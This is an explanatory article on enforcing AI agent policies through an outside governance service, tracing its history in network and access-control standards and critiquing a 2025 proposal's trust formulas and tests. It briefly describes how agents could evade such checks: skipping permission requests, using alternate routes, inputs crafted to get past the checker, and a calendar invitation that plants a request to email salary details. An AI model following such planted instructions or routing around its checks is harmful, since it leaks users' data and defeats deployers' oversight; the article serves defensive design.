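# Governance-as-a-service: enforcing AI agent policies through a shared outside service

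## What an outside governance service does and where the idea comes from

Governance-as-a-service (GaaS) enforces rules for AI agents through a service that runs separately from them. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as databases, email or payments. The service checks each action an agent proposes, allows or blocks it, and keeps a record. Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary (2025) named the idea in *Governance-as-a-Service* and tested a prototype in simulations of essay writing and stock trading, though most of the idea's parts are much older.

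### One email, step by step

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support agent. A customer's washing machine has broken, and the agent is about to email a summary of the case to an outside repair firm. The retailer is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent to work and whose rules it should follow. One of its rules is that customer details may go only to firms on an approved list. The retailer has hired another company, the *governance provider*, to run the checks. (The developer of the language model inside the agent is typically a different company again.)

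In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) trace an email of this kind through a system they built at the company Aurite AI. The service identifies the agent before the agent does anything. A small helper program next to the agent obtains a credential that expires within minutes. The platform issues the credential based on facts that the agent's software cannot choose, such as where it is running. If the service instead relied on a name that the agent wrote into its own request, the agent could use whichever name carried the most permissions.

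Then the model selects the email tool and writes the recipient, subject and body. The *enforcement point* holds an action back until a verdict arrives, then carries out the verdict. It stops the email and sends a description of it to the *decision point*, which evaluates proposed actions against the rules. The decision point checks whether the recipient is on the approved list. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the same request also triggers a check of whether an operator has switched this agent off, so an emergency stop takes effect at the agent's next action. If the repair firm is on the list, the enforcement point lets the email go out; otherwise, the agent receives a refusal.

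The retailer may also never have defined "send an email" as a kind of action. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any undefined action. It stores the names of the action and its parameters but not the parameters' values, because nobody has yet worked out which values are sensitive. The retailer's staff can then see what the agent attempted and define the action.

Last, the service logs the verdict. Each log entry carries a signature and a mathematical fingerprint that ties it to earlier entries, which makes later changes detectable. The retailer can export the entries and check them with a separate program, without using the provider's systems.

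The service only checks the email against the rules. If the agent has summarised the wrong customer's case and the recipient is on the list, the email goes out unless a rule catches the mistake. Oswal and Cadeddu also concede that every step would run identically if someone had replaced one of the agent's software components with a compromised version. In their design, the agent's side must request permission, so the service does not check an agent that skips the request.

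### Three meanings of "service"

The word "service" covers three arrangements here, and an argument for one is often no argument for the others.

An outside service can be a component that runs outside the agent's own process. The retailer could write this component and run it on its own machines. The main advantage is that a bug or break-in that disables the agent's code does not automatically disable the check. The drawback is that every action has to wait for a network round trip, an evaluation of the rules and a write to storage. The component also takes engineering work. Oswal and Cadeddu put a governed agent at several times the code of an equivalent ungoverned one, although most of that code can be reused for the next agent.

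It can also mean one service that all of an organisation's agents share. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) argues for this arrangement because enforcing a rule separately in each agent's framework produces several implementations that are hard to keep consistent. It proposes putting the rules in a layer that is independent of any framework or model provider. For the retailer, one edit to the approved list would then reach the support, returns and purchasing agents together. The service could also keep *shared state*, meaning facts that span many agents, such as which of them has read restricted data. The drawback is that a mistaken edit or an outage would also reach every agent at once.

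Finally, it can mean a product that an outside company sells to many organisations, each of them a *tenant* of the same service. The appeal is largely lower cost, because the provider can spread the work of building a rule engine over its customers. According to the developers of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine for evaluating rules, such an engine needs a well-defined language, parsers and compilers, programming interfaces, and tools for debugging and profiling. But the provider may receive the details of the retailer's emails, its staff may be able to change the checks, and the retailer may find it hard to leave.

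Those last objections don't apply to a checker that the retailer runs itself. The argument about failures is not a reason to buy from an outside provider either, since a separate process in the retailer's own data centre also isolates the check from the agent. This distinction matters for the 2025 proposal, in which Gaurav and colleagues call their design an external service and compare it with storage and computing power. That suggests a commercial cloud product, but their simulations had no outside provider and no tenants.

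### Where the design comes from

The split between deciding and enforcing comes from network engineering. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) deals with routers that receive requests to reserve bandwidth. Routers could already check whether capacity was free, but network managers also wanted the decision to depend on who was asking, for which application and at what time of day. The framework put a "policy enforcement point" in the router and a "policy decision point", usually on a remote server. The router sends a request, the server returns a decision, and the router admits or rejects the reservation. The router must contact the server even when a request contains no policy information, because otherwise a requester could escape control by leaving the information out. This requirement carries over directly to agents.

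*The COPS (Common Open Policy Service) Protocol* (Durham, Boyle and colleagues, 2000) specifies the messages that pass between the two points. A router may make a provisional decision, but it must send that decision to the remote server and follow the server's response, which is final. If the connection drops, the router decides locally while it looks for a backup server.

A companion specification, *COPS Usage for Policy Provisioning (COPS-PR)* (Chan, Seligson and colleagues, 2001), distinguished *outsourcing*, where the device sends a query for each event and waits for the answer, from *provisioning*, where the server sends the rules to the device in advance and updates them when something changes. For the retailer, outsourcing means sending the provider a description of every email and holding the email until the provider answers. With provisioning, the provider sends the rule and the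 approved list to a checker on the retailer's own systems. The emails are checked in house and can still go out if the connection fails, but the local copy of the list may be out of date, and the checker may lack information about what the retailer's other agents have just done. The RFC Editor's *Moved to Historic* (2016) announced the retirement of the provisioning protocol, but anyone buying a governance service still has to choose between the two approaches.

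The standards body OASIS applied the same split to access control for data and applications with XACML, a language for access rules that it first ratified in 2003. Engineers call the approach *externalised authorisation*: the application sends a request to a decision point instead of containing its own permission rules. The current full standard, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), also includes a policy administration point, where rules are created, and a policy information point, which supplies the facts that the rules refer to. In the email example, the information point would be the database of approved repair firms. An error in that database will produce a wrong verdict even if the rule is right. XACML allows four answers: permit, deny, "not applicable" when no rule covers the request, and "indeterminate" when the evaluation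 fails. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the enforcement point does in the last two cases.

The most direct technical forerunner is Open Policy Agent. Its developers objected that policy is often hard-coded in the software it governs, so they separated the two, letting the people responsible for a rule read, write, version and distribute it on its own. Under this approach, called *policy-as-code*, rules are written in a form that a machine can evaluate, then stored and versioned like software. The retailer's compliance staff could use it to change the rule about repair firms without touching the agent's code, and could later look up what the rule was on a given day. The approach caught on well before AI agents did. By the time Open Policy Agent "graduated", a mark of maturity among open-source cloud projects, its packaged software had been downloaded more than 39 million times.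 Its creators have since joined Apple, a large user of the engine, and Open Policy Agent remains open source.

Rules kept separate from the agent's code can still be checked inside the agent. *Three-Body Problem for Policy*, from Styra, the company where the engine began, lists several ways to run the engine: as a library inside the application's process, as a helper program beside it, or as a central service. With the library, the retailer gets readable, versioned rules, but a crash or break-in in the agent can also disable the check.

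Gaurav and colleagues cite Open Policy Agent as a predecessor but object that such systems serve infrastructure rather than autonomous decision-makers. This objection is only partly convincing, because Oswal and Cadeddu evaluate agents' actions with Cedar, an existing general-purpose authorisation language, so older policy engines can evidently handle agents. The limitation they see is that these languages are designed for policy writers who know the list of possible actions.

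### Ethics as a service

The "as a service" part of the name has a separate precedent in *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021). The paper examines how a company that builds AI could turn ethical principles into practice, using three cloud computing products as models. It deals with who should hold responsibility and includes no mechanism for blocking actions.

Buying finished software corresponds to an outside party that writes the principles, prescribes the process and audits the result. They considered this too strict, and noted that finished software offers few options for customisation and often carries a high risk of lock-in. Renting bare infrastructure corresponds to a company that does everything itself, including the audit. They considered this too flexible because the company can bend the process to look good. They preferred the model that corresponds to renting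 a platform. An independent board develops the ethical code in discussion with the people it affects, approves a set of tools and audits the company's conduct. The company's own staff work out what each principle means for their product, choose among the approved tools and explain their choices in public.

Morley and colleagues also warned against handing everything over. Fully external review can leave employees less skilled and less inclined to feel responsible, while internal auditors have conflicts of interest. They said that whether their compromise works in practice was "yet to be seen", and the partial pilot they mentioned was at Digital Catapult, a British organisation to which several of them had ties. The proposal therefore has little evidence behind it, but the warning about external review also applies to a governance provider. The retailer can rent the system that evaluates its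 rules and still write the rules itself. A contract that bundles the two could weaken its employees' skills and sense of responsibility.

### Why agents revived the idea

A programmer can list every call that an ordinary program makes by reading its code. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that no such list exists for an agent, because a model picks the tool and generates the parameters while the agent is running. Older controls work at the wrong level of detail. For example, a network rule that lets the support agent reach the mail server doesn't restrict which recipients it may write to. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that design-time controls are not enough, and extends the argument to rules about whole sequences of steps.

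The easy alternative is to put the rule in the agent's instructions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) rejects this as a safeguard because a language model's reasoning is non-deterministic and the model may not follow a rule it is given. The check should therefore be deterministic and run at the point where the action executes. Products from Microsoft and Cisco are already built on this premise.

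A deterministic check could still sit inside the agent's own program. Oswal and Cadeddu say this is the most common approach but consider it the weakest structurally. The check shares a "failure domain" with the agent, meaning that one fault can disable both. The same team also edits both, in the same release and under the same pressure, so a developer who needs the support agent working by Friday can loosen a check that blocks it. And if the repair firm's customer later complains, anyone who already distrusts the retailer will not believe a record that the agent's own program produced.

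These arguments are based on design rather than measurement. Oswal and Cadeddu say that their work is not an evaluation. Their system runs in a small number of private pilots, and their company has an interest in the conclusion. Moving a check outside the agent protects it from the agent's failures, but the check can still fail on its own. They report that one of their own components, which was supposed to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready.

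They also accept that checks inside the agent are simpler, faster and sufficient when the possible actions are few and known in advance, everything stays within one organisation's systems, and no outsider will ever need to be convinced of what happened. An agent that can only file incoming complaints under one of five headings would probably meet all three conditions, but one that writes its own emails to outside firms would not.

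### What a deployer has to decide

For the retailer, taking up the idea comes down to a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones:

1. Whether the evidence for the 2025 proposal, which comes from simulations, is good enough to build on.
2. Who runs the checks, and where the enforcement point sits so that no email can go around it.
3. Which rules to write. "Approved firms only" is easy for a machine to evaluate. "Share no more than the repair requires" is much harder.
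4. What the provider may see and change: the whole email or just the recipient, and whether its staff can edit the approved list.
5. What happens when the service is slow or unreachable. Emails can wait (*fail-closed*) or go out unchecked (*fail-open*).
6. What records to demand, so that someone other than the provider can establish what it allowed.
7. Who answers for an email that should never have left, and how the retailer would move its rules and records to another provider.
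8. Whether the whole arrangement is worth more than it costs, compared with simpler checks that the retailer runs itself.

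## How the 2025 proposal works and what its tests show

Gaurav and colleagues ran essay and trading simulations in which a checker sat between the language models and the outside world. The checker handled arithmetic rules well, such as a cap on trade size. The trust score is the most distinctive part of the proposal, but there is much less reason to rely on it, because the researchers define it in two incompatible ways and some of their reported scores fit neither definition. They also never ran the checker as a service that could be slow, shared or unreachable.

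### From a proposed action to a verdict

People write the rules in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Each rule has an identifier, a description, a pattern, a type and a severity between 0 and 1. The pattern is either a regular expression, which searches text for particular strings of characters, or a condition that is true or false. The policy loader reads and validates the file, then prepares the patterns for fast matching.

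When an agent proposes an action, the violation checker compares it with the active rules. It can also use the agent's identity, the type of action, the resources involved and the agent's earlier violations. The checker returns yes or no for each rule, and always returns the same result for the same input. The researchers prefer this to a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether an action breaks a rule written in ordinary language, because people can see exactly why a pattern matched. Each check covers one action, whereas *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes rules about an agent's *execution path*, the sequence of steps it has taken so far in a task.

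Any matches go to the enforcement engine. It updates the agent's *trust factor*, a running score of how well the agent has followed the rules, and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or escalate. Only actions that the engine clears reach the outside world. For critical violations, the engine can also send an alert or call a function in another system. A single layer therefore serves as both the decision point and the enforcement point.

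The system then adds a line to an audit log with the time, the agent, the rule, the type and severity of the violation, the agent's trust before and after, and the verdict. In the researchers' example, a writing agent breaks a rule of severity 0.7, its trust falls from 0.82 to 0.78, and it gets a warning. The log has no column for the action itself, so a reviewer would need another record to see what the agent tried to do.

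The retailer's rule about repair firms would suit this pipeline. Its condition would be true whenever the recipient isn't on the approved list, and the pipeline would then block the email as a violation.

The one complete rule that the researchers print is meant to stop hate speech, and its pattern matches any text containing "racist", "hate" or "discriminate". Applied literally, it would catch an essay that condemns racist laws, as well as the word "whatever", which contains "hate". It would miss "racism", "discrimination" and any abuse that avoids the three strings. The researchers say that their rules can detect things like fake neutrality without hardcoding patterns for specific content, but this rule hardcodes such a pattern. A deployer could write better patterns, but a deterministic check with a poor condition will still block the wrong text, even if the reason for each block is visible.

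### Rule types and the agent's history

The three types of rule take their names from institutional theory, which studies how organisations come to behave alike through force, professional norms and imitation. According to the main text, a *coercive* rule always blocks an action that breaks it, however much trust the agent has built up. A *normative* rule produces a warning and lets the action proceed. The researchers suggest it for matters such as biased or non-inclusive language, where they would rather guide the agent than stop it.

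A *mimetic* rule concerns good practice, such as giving an essay an introduction, a body and a conclusion. The appendix describes mimetic enforcement as a reward in which agents that imitate high-performing peers lose less trust. But neither version of the trust formula includes this reward, and both subtract trust when an agent breaks a mimetic rule.

For rules that are not coercive, the verdict can depend on the agent's history, which the researchers call adaptive enforcement. An agent in good standing gets a warning the first time it breaks a particular rule. If it keeps breaking the rule, or its trust level is already low, the system escalates the case to a person. When an action breaks several rules at once, the system applies the strictest verdict, ranking block above escalate and escalate above warn. Below a critical trust level, the system may block everything the agent does.

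Suppose the retailer adds a normative rule that emails should not promise a repair date. The first time the support agent promises one, the email goes out and the agent gets a warning. After several more promises, the case goes to a member of staff. The researchers don't specify whether the system holds the email until that person decides. The retailer would have to settle this before going live, because an email can't be recalled once it reaches the customer. The researchers allow a person to release a blocked action, and suggest that high-risk settings could require several approvals. They also want agents and users to be able to request a human review when a rule seems to have been triggered wrongly.

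A decision table in the appendix sorts agents into high, medium and low trust. A low-trust agent is blocked for breaking any rule, and a medium-trust agent is blocked for breaking a coercive rule. But a high-trust agent that breaks a coercive rule gets only a warning and a lower score, which contradicts both the main text and the appendix's own definition of coercive enforcement a few lines earlier.

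An engineer building the system has to choose between the table's version and the main text's. Under the table's version, the retailer's best-behaved agent could email a customer's details to an unlisted firm and receive only a warning. The main text's version is clearly safer. A long clean record is some evidence about the agent's usual work, but it's weak evidence about unusual actions, which are the main reason to have a strict limit.

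### Two trust formulas that disagree

The trust factor combines two things: how often an agent has broken each type of rule, and how serious its recent violations were. Let $N$ be the number of actions the agent has taken, and let $V_c$, $V_n$ and $V_m$ be its counts of coercive, normative and mimetic violations. Each count has a weight, $w_c$, $w_n$ or $w_m$. The severity sum $S$, with weight $w_s$, adds up the severity of every violation but shrinks the older ones:

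$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \lambda^{N-t} s_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the severity of action $t$, or zero if the action broke no rule. The decay factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so a violation counts in full when it happens and less after each further action.

The main text defines trust as

$$T = w_n\left(1-\frac{V_n}{N}\right) + w_c\left(1-\frac{V_c}{N}\right) + w_m\left(1-\frac{V_m}{N}\right) - w_s S$$

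and the appendix defines it as

$$T = 1 - \frac{w_c V_c + w_n V_n + w_m V_m + w_s S}{N + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The appendix calls its version "the published formula", as if the two were the same.

A perfect agent scores 1 under the appendix's formula but $w_c + w_n + w_m$ under the main text's. For trading, the researchers recommend weights of 0.9 for coercive violations, 0.4 for normative ones, 0.2 for mimetic ones and 0.6 for severity. The first three add up to a maximum score of 1.5 under the main text's formula.

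The larger difference is in how much a single serious violation lowers the trust score. Suppose a trading agent has taken 1,000 actions and only the latest broke a rule, a coercive one of severity 0.9. The severity sum is 0.9, so the severity penalty is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The main formula subtracts this in full, together with 0.0009 for the violation count, and gives about 0.96 out of 1.5, a loss of over a third. The appendix formula adds 0.9 for the violation to the 0.54, divides the total by 1,000 and gives about 0.999 out of 1, which is almost no loss.

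The same calculation for agents with shorter records gives a fuller picture:

| Agent's record, with the recommended trading weights | Main text (maximum 1.5) | Appendix (maximum 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 actions, no violations | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 actions, the last a coercive violation of severity 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 10 actions, the last a coercive violation of severity 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
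| 1 action, a coercive violation of severity 0.9 | 0.06 | −0.44 |

The appendix states that trust always lies between 0 and 1, but the bottom row has a value outside that range. The formula is harsh on new agents and extremely lenient with old ones. The severity term is meant to keep an agent with a few grave violations from looking trustworthy, but dividing it by the number of actions largely cancels its effect for any agent that has taken many actions.

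The decision table makes this a practical problem. Suppose the retailer sets the threshold for high trust at 0.9 and uses a decay factor of 0.9 (the researchers don't recommend a value for either). An agent with 1,000 clean actions could then break a coercive rule of severity 0.9 about 120 times in a row, receiving only warnings, before its score fell low enough for it to be blocked.

An agent can also build trust by doing many trivial tasks, since both formulas count all actions alike. Answering a thousand questions about opening hours offsets a past data leak as much as handling a thousand repair cases correctly. Under the appendix formula, an agent with no history scores 1, so a blocked agent that returned under a new identity would start with full trust.

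The main formula handles a sudden serious violation better, but its penalty fades quickly. With a decay factor of 0.9, the penalty of 0.54 shrinks to less than 0.07 after twenty clean actions. A busy support agent might take twenty actions in a few minutes, before any human had looked at the violation. A decay factor closer to 1 would make the penalty last longer, but repeated violations would then push the score far below zero, and the main text sets no minimum score.

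The score is not a conservative estimate of the probability that the agent's next action will follow all the rules, although the appendix also interprets it that way. If a trading agent breaks a single mimetic rule with every trade, its score settles near 0.8, because mimetic violations have a weight of only 0.2. Yet nothing in the agent's record suggests that its next trade will comply.

To choose the weights, the researchers simulated agents taking 100 actions each, with violations drawn at random from the patterns in their main experiments. They varied one weight at a time from 0.1 to 1 while holding the others at 0.5. Trust fell fastest as they raised the coercive weight and slowest as they raised the mimetic one. Moderate changes to the weights did not alter which agents ranked highest. The researchers then picked weights that balanced sensitivity to important violations against stability.

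This shows how the score responds to its settings, but not whether the score is useful, because the researchers did not check whether agents with lower trust went on to break more rules. A deployer with a few months of logs could check this. The researchers also report that trust responded non-linearly to the severity weight, which is odd because in both formulas the score is a straight-line function of that weight for any given set of violations. Perhaps the code cuts scores off at zero or uses a third formula.

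The symbols α and β, which stand for weights, swap meanings between the paper's main text and its appendix. The recommended values follow the appendix, so anyone who copied them into the main formula letter by letter would give coercive violations a weight of 0.4 instead of the intended 0.9.

### The essay simulation

Five agents worked in sequence on each essay. One proposed topics, one selected a topic, one wrote a draft, one revised it, and one checked the grammar. The researchers ran the agents on three open models, Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and gave them deliberately controversial topics. The first run had no governance. In the second, the service checked the agents' output, and a "trust agent" kept the scores. The third added adversarial behaviour, such as prompts meant to elicit hate speech.

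Essays had to follow eight rules. Four prohibited hate speech, plagiarism, invented facts and phrases that fake compliance. The others required a minimum length, a structure with an introduction, body and conclusion, several perspectives, and evidence for claims.

A program can easily measure length, but it is much less clear how a pattern could recognise an invented fact or a missing perspective, and the researchers don't explain how theirs did. If a language model made those judgements, the checks were not deterministic and, for these rules, lacked the main advantage the researchers claim over judge models. If simple patterns made them, the results provide little evidence about the essays' quality.

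No essay passed the audit in the ungoverned run. In the governed run, one essay by Qwen3 passed, which the researchers report as a pass rate of 6.7%, or one in fifteen. They describe a marginal improvement in structure, but a difference of one essay could easily be luck. It is also hard to see how the service would have improved the writing, because the researchers say it audited these essays without coercively modifying them, and they do not describe agents rewriting a draft after a warning. The run does show that three models writing on difficult topics nearly always failed this particular set of rules.

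The appendix counts individual actions as well as finished essays. Of 180 actions in the governed run, the service allowed 120, warned about 45, blocked 12 and escalated 3. In the adversarial run, it allowed 80, warned about 60, blocked 30 and escalated 10. The stricter verdicts became more common when the agents behaved worse, as they should have. There is no count of how many of the 80 allowed actions were harmful, which is the number a deployer would most want, and no account of what a human reviewer decided about the escalated ones.

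The trust scores are difficult to interpret. The average was around 0.15 in the ungoverned run. In the governed run, it was 1.63 for DeepSeek-R1, 2.08 for Llama 3 and 2.28 for Qwen3. With the recommended essay weights of 0.6 for coercive, 0.8 for normative and 0.3 for mimetic violations, the main formula allows a maximum score of 1.7. The Llama 3 and Qwen3 averages exceed that maximum, and all three governed averages exceed the appendix formula's maximum of 1. Larger weights could produce such scores, but the researchers report none.

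Every model's score fell in the adversarial run, as it should, to 1.33, 1.55 and 1.70 respectively. But the thresholds in the appendix lie between 0 and 1, so the average agent would count as highly trusted even while under attack.

The essay weights also make a normative violation reduce trust more than a coercive one before severity is counted. Strangely, using a phrase that fakes compliance can therefore reduce trust more than inventing a fact. The researchers explain the high normative weight by saying that essays should emphasise fairness and diversity of argument, but in their list of rules they class the requirement for multiple perspectives as mimetic, the type with the lowest weight.

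### The trading simulation

The trading test is more convincing because its rules are so much clearer. Agents running on the same three models received historical market data and the state of their own portfolios. Each day they proposed to buy, sell or hold, and in what quantity. The checker compared each proposal with five rules:

- No position may exceed 5% of the portfolio's net value (coercive).
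- No buying with less than $500 in cash (coercive).
- No short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price falls (coercive).
- At most 50 trades per asset per day (normative).
- No buying when a standard momentum indicator is above 80, and no selling when it is below 20 (mimetic).

All of these are comparisons between numbers the system already has. In the governed run, the service blocked 33 of 42 proposed trades, all for exceeding the 5% limit. This is a fair demonstration that a check outside the model can stop an action the model has chosen, as long as the action has to pass through the check.

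This demonstration is narrow, though, because four of the five rules played no part in the result. Neither did the trust factor, since the system, as the main text describes it, blocks a coercive violation whatever the agent's score. A few lines of ordinary code comparing the size of each trade with a limit would have blocked the same 33 trades.

The run also casts some doubt on the researchers' statement that the service preserves throughput (the amount of work done), because only 9 of 42 trades went ahead. It is unclear whether the agents knew about the limit or could revise a trade after a refusal. Cutting an oversized order to 5% would have been an obvious remedy. The researchers mention redirecting risky behaviour in the abstract, but none of the four verdicts changes an action. A deployer whose agents keep hitting the same limit would do better to tell them the limit and keep the block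 in case they still exceed it.

For the adversarial run, the researchers injected rule-breaking trades for particular assets on particular days. The service blocked 693 of 710 proposals, escalated 5, warned about 5 and allowed 7. Each model had more than 380 violations, for a total of more than 1,100 across all models. Many of the proposals must therefore have broken more than one rule. The violations now included low cash and extreme values of the momentum indicator as well as oversized positions.

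The 98% block rate doesn't show how accurately the service judged proposals, because a checker that refused everything would have blocked 100%. Measuring accuracy would require knowing how many of the 710 proposals should have been allowed and how many of the injected violations were among the 7 that the service did allow. The researchers logged the injected trades to make this comparison, but they don't report it in their account of the run. They also list growth in asset values among their measures and say that the service worked towards a better balance of risk and reward, but they give no returns.

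Average trust was 0.727 in the ungoverned run, 0.673 in the governed run and 0.639 in the adversarial run. The researchers take the small drop as a sign that the penalties are proportionate. It could also mean that the score barely changes when agents misbehave. The gap between the ungoverned and adversarial averages is 0.088, only slightly more than the ungoverned run's standard deviation of 0.079. A manager watching the scores could easily have missed that some agents were trying to break the rules.

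These numbers don't fit the formulas well either. The researchers describe the ungoverned agents as perfectly compliant by definition, since no rules applied to them. With the recommended weights, every such agent would score exactly 1.5 or 1, depending on the formula, so scores would not vary between agents. If the agents in the governed run are treated as a single group, their 33 coercive violations in 42 actions would give a score of at most 0.29 under the appendix formula. The reported average is more than twice that.

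### The comparison with other filters

The appendix compares GaaS with three other ways of stopping harmful output. The first is a keyword filter with 150 prohibited terms and 10 phrases related to financial risk. The second is OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that scores text for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. The third is a copy of Llama 3 that the researchers fine-tuned to follow a set of written principles, an approach called constitutional AI.

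Precision is the share of blocked actions that really were harmful. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the system blocked.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword filter | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Constitutional AI agent | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| GaaS | 0.95 | 0.90 |

GaaS does better on both measures, but the comparison favours it. Its rules were written for these two simulations, while OpenAI's classifier was built for general text and has no category for a trade that exceeds 5% of a portfolio. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may misjudge specialised material. They don't explain who decided which actions were harmful. If "harmful" meant "breaks one of the GaaS rules", the test largely measured how closely the other methods agreed with GaaS.

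More importantly, none of the three is an external policy engine, so the table doesn't help a buyer choose between this design and an existing engine such as Open Policy Agent. The paper describes five other frameworks for governing agents but does not run them.

The 2025 paper credits the high scores to the combination of fixed rules and trust history, and says that remembering past violations reduced false alarms. A simple test of this would have been to run the same rules with the trust factor switched off. Without that comparison, it remains possible that the fixed rules account for the whole advantage. The trust factor also has contradictory definitions, so a deployer who borrows from this design could reasonably begin with the rules alone.

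Precision also depends heavily on how common violations are, and they were very common in these simulations. If half of the actions in the comparison were harmful, a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90 imply that GaaS wrongly blocked about 4.7% of the harmless actions. If the retailer's agent sent 10,000 emails a month and 100 of them broke a rule, a service with the same error rates would stop 90 of the bad emails and about 470 harmless ones. Only about one in six blocked emails would have broken a rule, and 10 bad emails would still go out.

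A simple rule such as the approved list should do far better than that, provided the list is correct. The calculation matters more for rules about the content of an email. The retailer could get its own numbers by replaying a month of past emails through the proposed rules and having staff review samples of the blocked and allowed emails.

The researchers also tested inputs designed to get past the checker, 100 in each of three classes. At first, 40%, 35% and 50% got through. After the researchers patched the rules, the shares fell to 10%, 15% and 20%.

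The researchers used the same inputs before and after the patches, so the second set of figures shows how well the patches handled attempts the researchers had already seen. New attempts would probably succeed more often. Between a tenth and a fifth of the known inputs still worked after the patches. The researchers reasonably consider quick rule updates a strength, but somebody has to notice each new evasion first. A buyer should ask a governance provider for results on inputs that its rule writers had not seen.

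### What the researchers did not test

The design is supposed to work without the agent's cooperation. This was almost automatically true in the simulations, because the researchers' own program passed every essay and trade to the checker, and the agents had no other route to the outside world. A company's support agent may have several other routes, such as a second email tool or a password left in a file, but the simulations included no equivalent.

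The researchers ran all their simulations on one Linux server with eight processor cores and 32 GB of memory, starting each with a single command. They describe no test in which an agent reached the checker over a network, and they didn't cut off the checker while agents were working. The experiments therefore don't test the checker as a service, either in the minimal sense of running outside the agent's own process or as a commercial product with many tenants.

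The 2025 tests did not measure delay either. In the paper's table comparing GaaS with other frameworks, the entry for GaaS's own challenges reads "Latency benchmarks needed". The trading agents decided once per simulated day, so even a very slow checker would not have changed the results. Such measurements are feasible. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that its later design took a median of 127 milliseconds to enforce a rule on a live e-commerce system.

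Gaurav and colleagues discuss four risks of real-world use. The checker could become a bottleneck, so they suggest evaluating rules in parallel and storing trust calculations for reuse. An overly broad rule could block large amounts of legitimate work, so they advise trying out rules in a separate test environment first. Rules could also miss the particulars of a field, so the researchers recommend testing across fields and regularly trying to break the system. Attackers could target the governance layer itself, so the researchers would isolate it and monitor it continuously. These precautions are sensible, but the researchers did not test how well they work. Their list also omits the risk that the service stops responding.

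Gaurav and colleagues posted the paper on 26 August 2025 and a second version the next day, which still contains both trust formulas and the conflicting rules for high-trust agents. They name a public GitHub repository for the code and say that complete logs accompany the paper. The code could show which formula produced the reported scores, but the repository does not appear in web searches. Until someone obtains the code and reruns it, the paper is the only evidence for the results.

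Later papers have taken up the idea without filling these gaps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual framework and has no experiments. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, list GaaS among emerging operational patterns, but the governance they tested was a written procedure placed in the agent's prompt. On simulated healthcare tasks, the procedure raised one leading model's success rate at obtaining prior authorisation for treatment from 24% to 40%, and produced no net gain for another model. These tests measured how well agents work with better instructions, but not how often an outside checker would stop an agent that ignores its instructions.

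## Choosing who runs the checks and where they sit

The 2025 simulations did not settle where the checker should sit or who should run it, so a deployer has to decide both. The checker's position probably matters more, because it limits which facts a rule can use and determines how easily an action can go unchecked, whoever runs the software.

The retailer could sensibly start by putting a checker in front of its tools, on its own systems or its cloud provider's, and setting the tools to accept connections only from the checker. It could then buy outside help for rules that need legal or industry expertise.

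### Where to stop an action

The support agent's email to the repair firm could meet a check at any of four points.

An *agent framework hook* is a place in the agent's own software where extra code can run before each tool call. This code has the most information because it can read the user's request, the plan and the steps so far. But it works only in that framework, and calls made outside the framework don't trigger it.

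A *tool gateway* is a separate server that requests pass through before reaching the tools. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on company servers, treats the gateway as the most important point of control. The gateway sends a policy engine the identity of the agent, user and tool, along with the arguments, which are the details of the request. A list of permitted tools isn't enough, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its arguments. For example, a command that sets how many copies of a program should run is routine when the number is five, but shuts the program down when it is zero.

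A *model endpoint* is the address to which the agent's software sends its prompts. A check there can remove personal details before they reach the model's developer, and it can read any tool call the model proposes in reply. It has no information about what the agent's software does next. For example, if the software emails a report every night on a timer, without calling the model, the email does not pass through the check.

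A *credential issuer* hands out the digital keys that tools require. If it refuses the agent a key to the mail system, the agent can't send email through that system, even if the model tries to. But the issuer usually decides before the agent writes the email, so it can't check what the email says. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article from the research firm Forrester, notes that identity controls limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

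*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the position of the checks matters. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a planted request to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the assistant proposes sending that email.

A check next to the model has the recipient's address and can block the email, but it can't trace the email to the invitation unless another component supplies that history. If a gateway at the email service receives only a valid credential and an outside address, it has to refuse all outside emails or let this one through. A check in the orchestrator, the software that runs the agent's steps, can connect the email to the invitation. But only a check at the email service can guarantee a refusal when a call bypasses the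 orchestrator.

Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks. Their example is reasoning rather than an experiment, but the trade-off looks real: checks near the model have more context, while checks near the resource are harder to avoid. Checking the retailer's approved list takes only the recipient's address, so a gateway is enough. Enforcing a rule against including details from another customer's case would also require a record of where each detail came from.

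### Central rules, local checks

The retailer can manage its rules in one place without sending every email there. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central control plane that holds the rules and sends them to a *sidecar*, a small program that runs beside each agent. The sidecar intercepts the agent's requests and allows them, removes sensitive parts, refuses them or asks a person. The control plane takes no part in individual decisions. This design applies network engineers' old provisioning model to agents and lets local checks continue through some outages.

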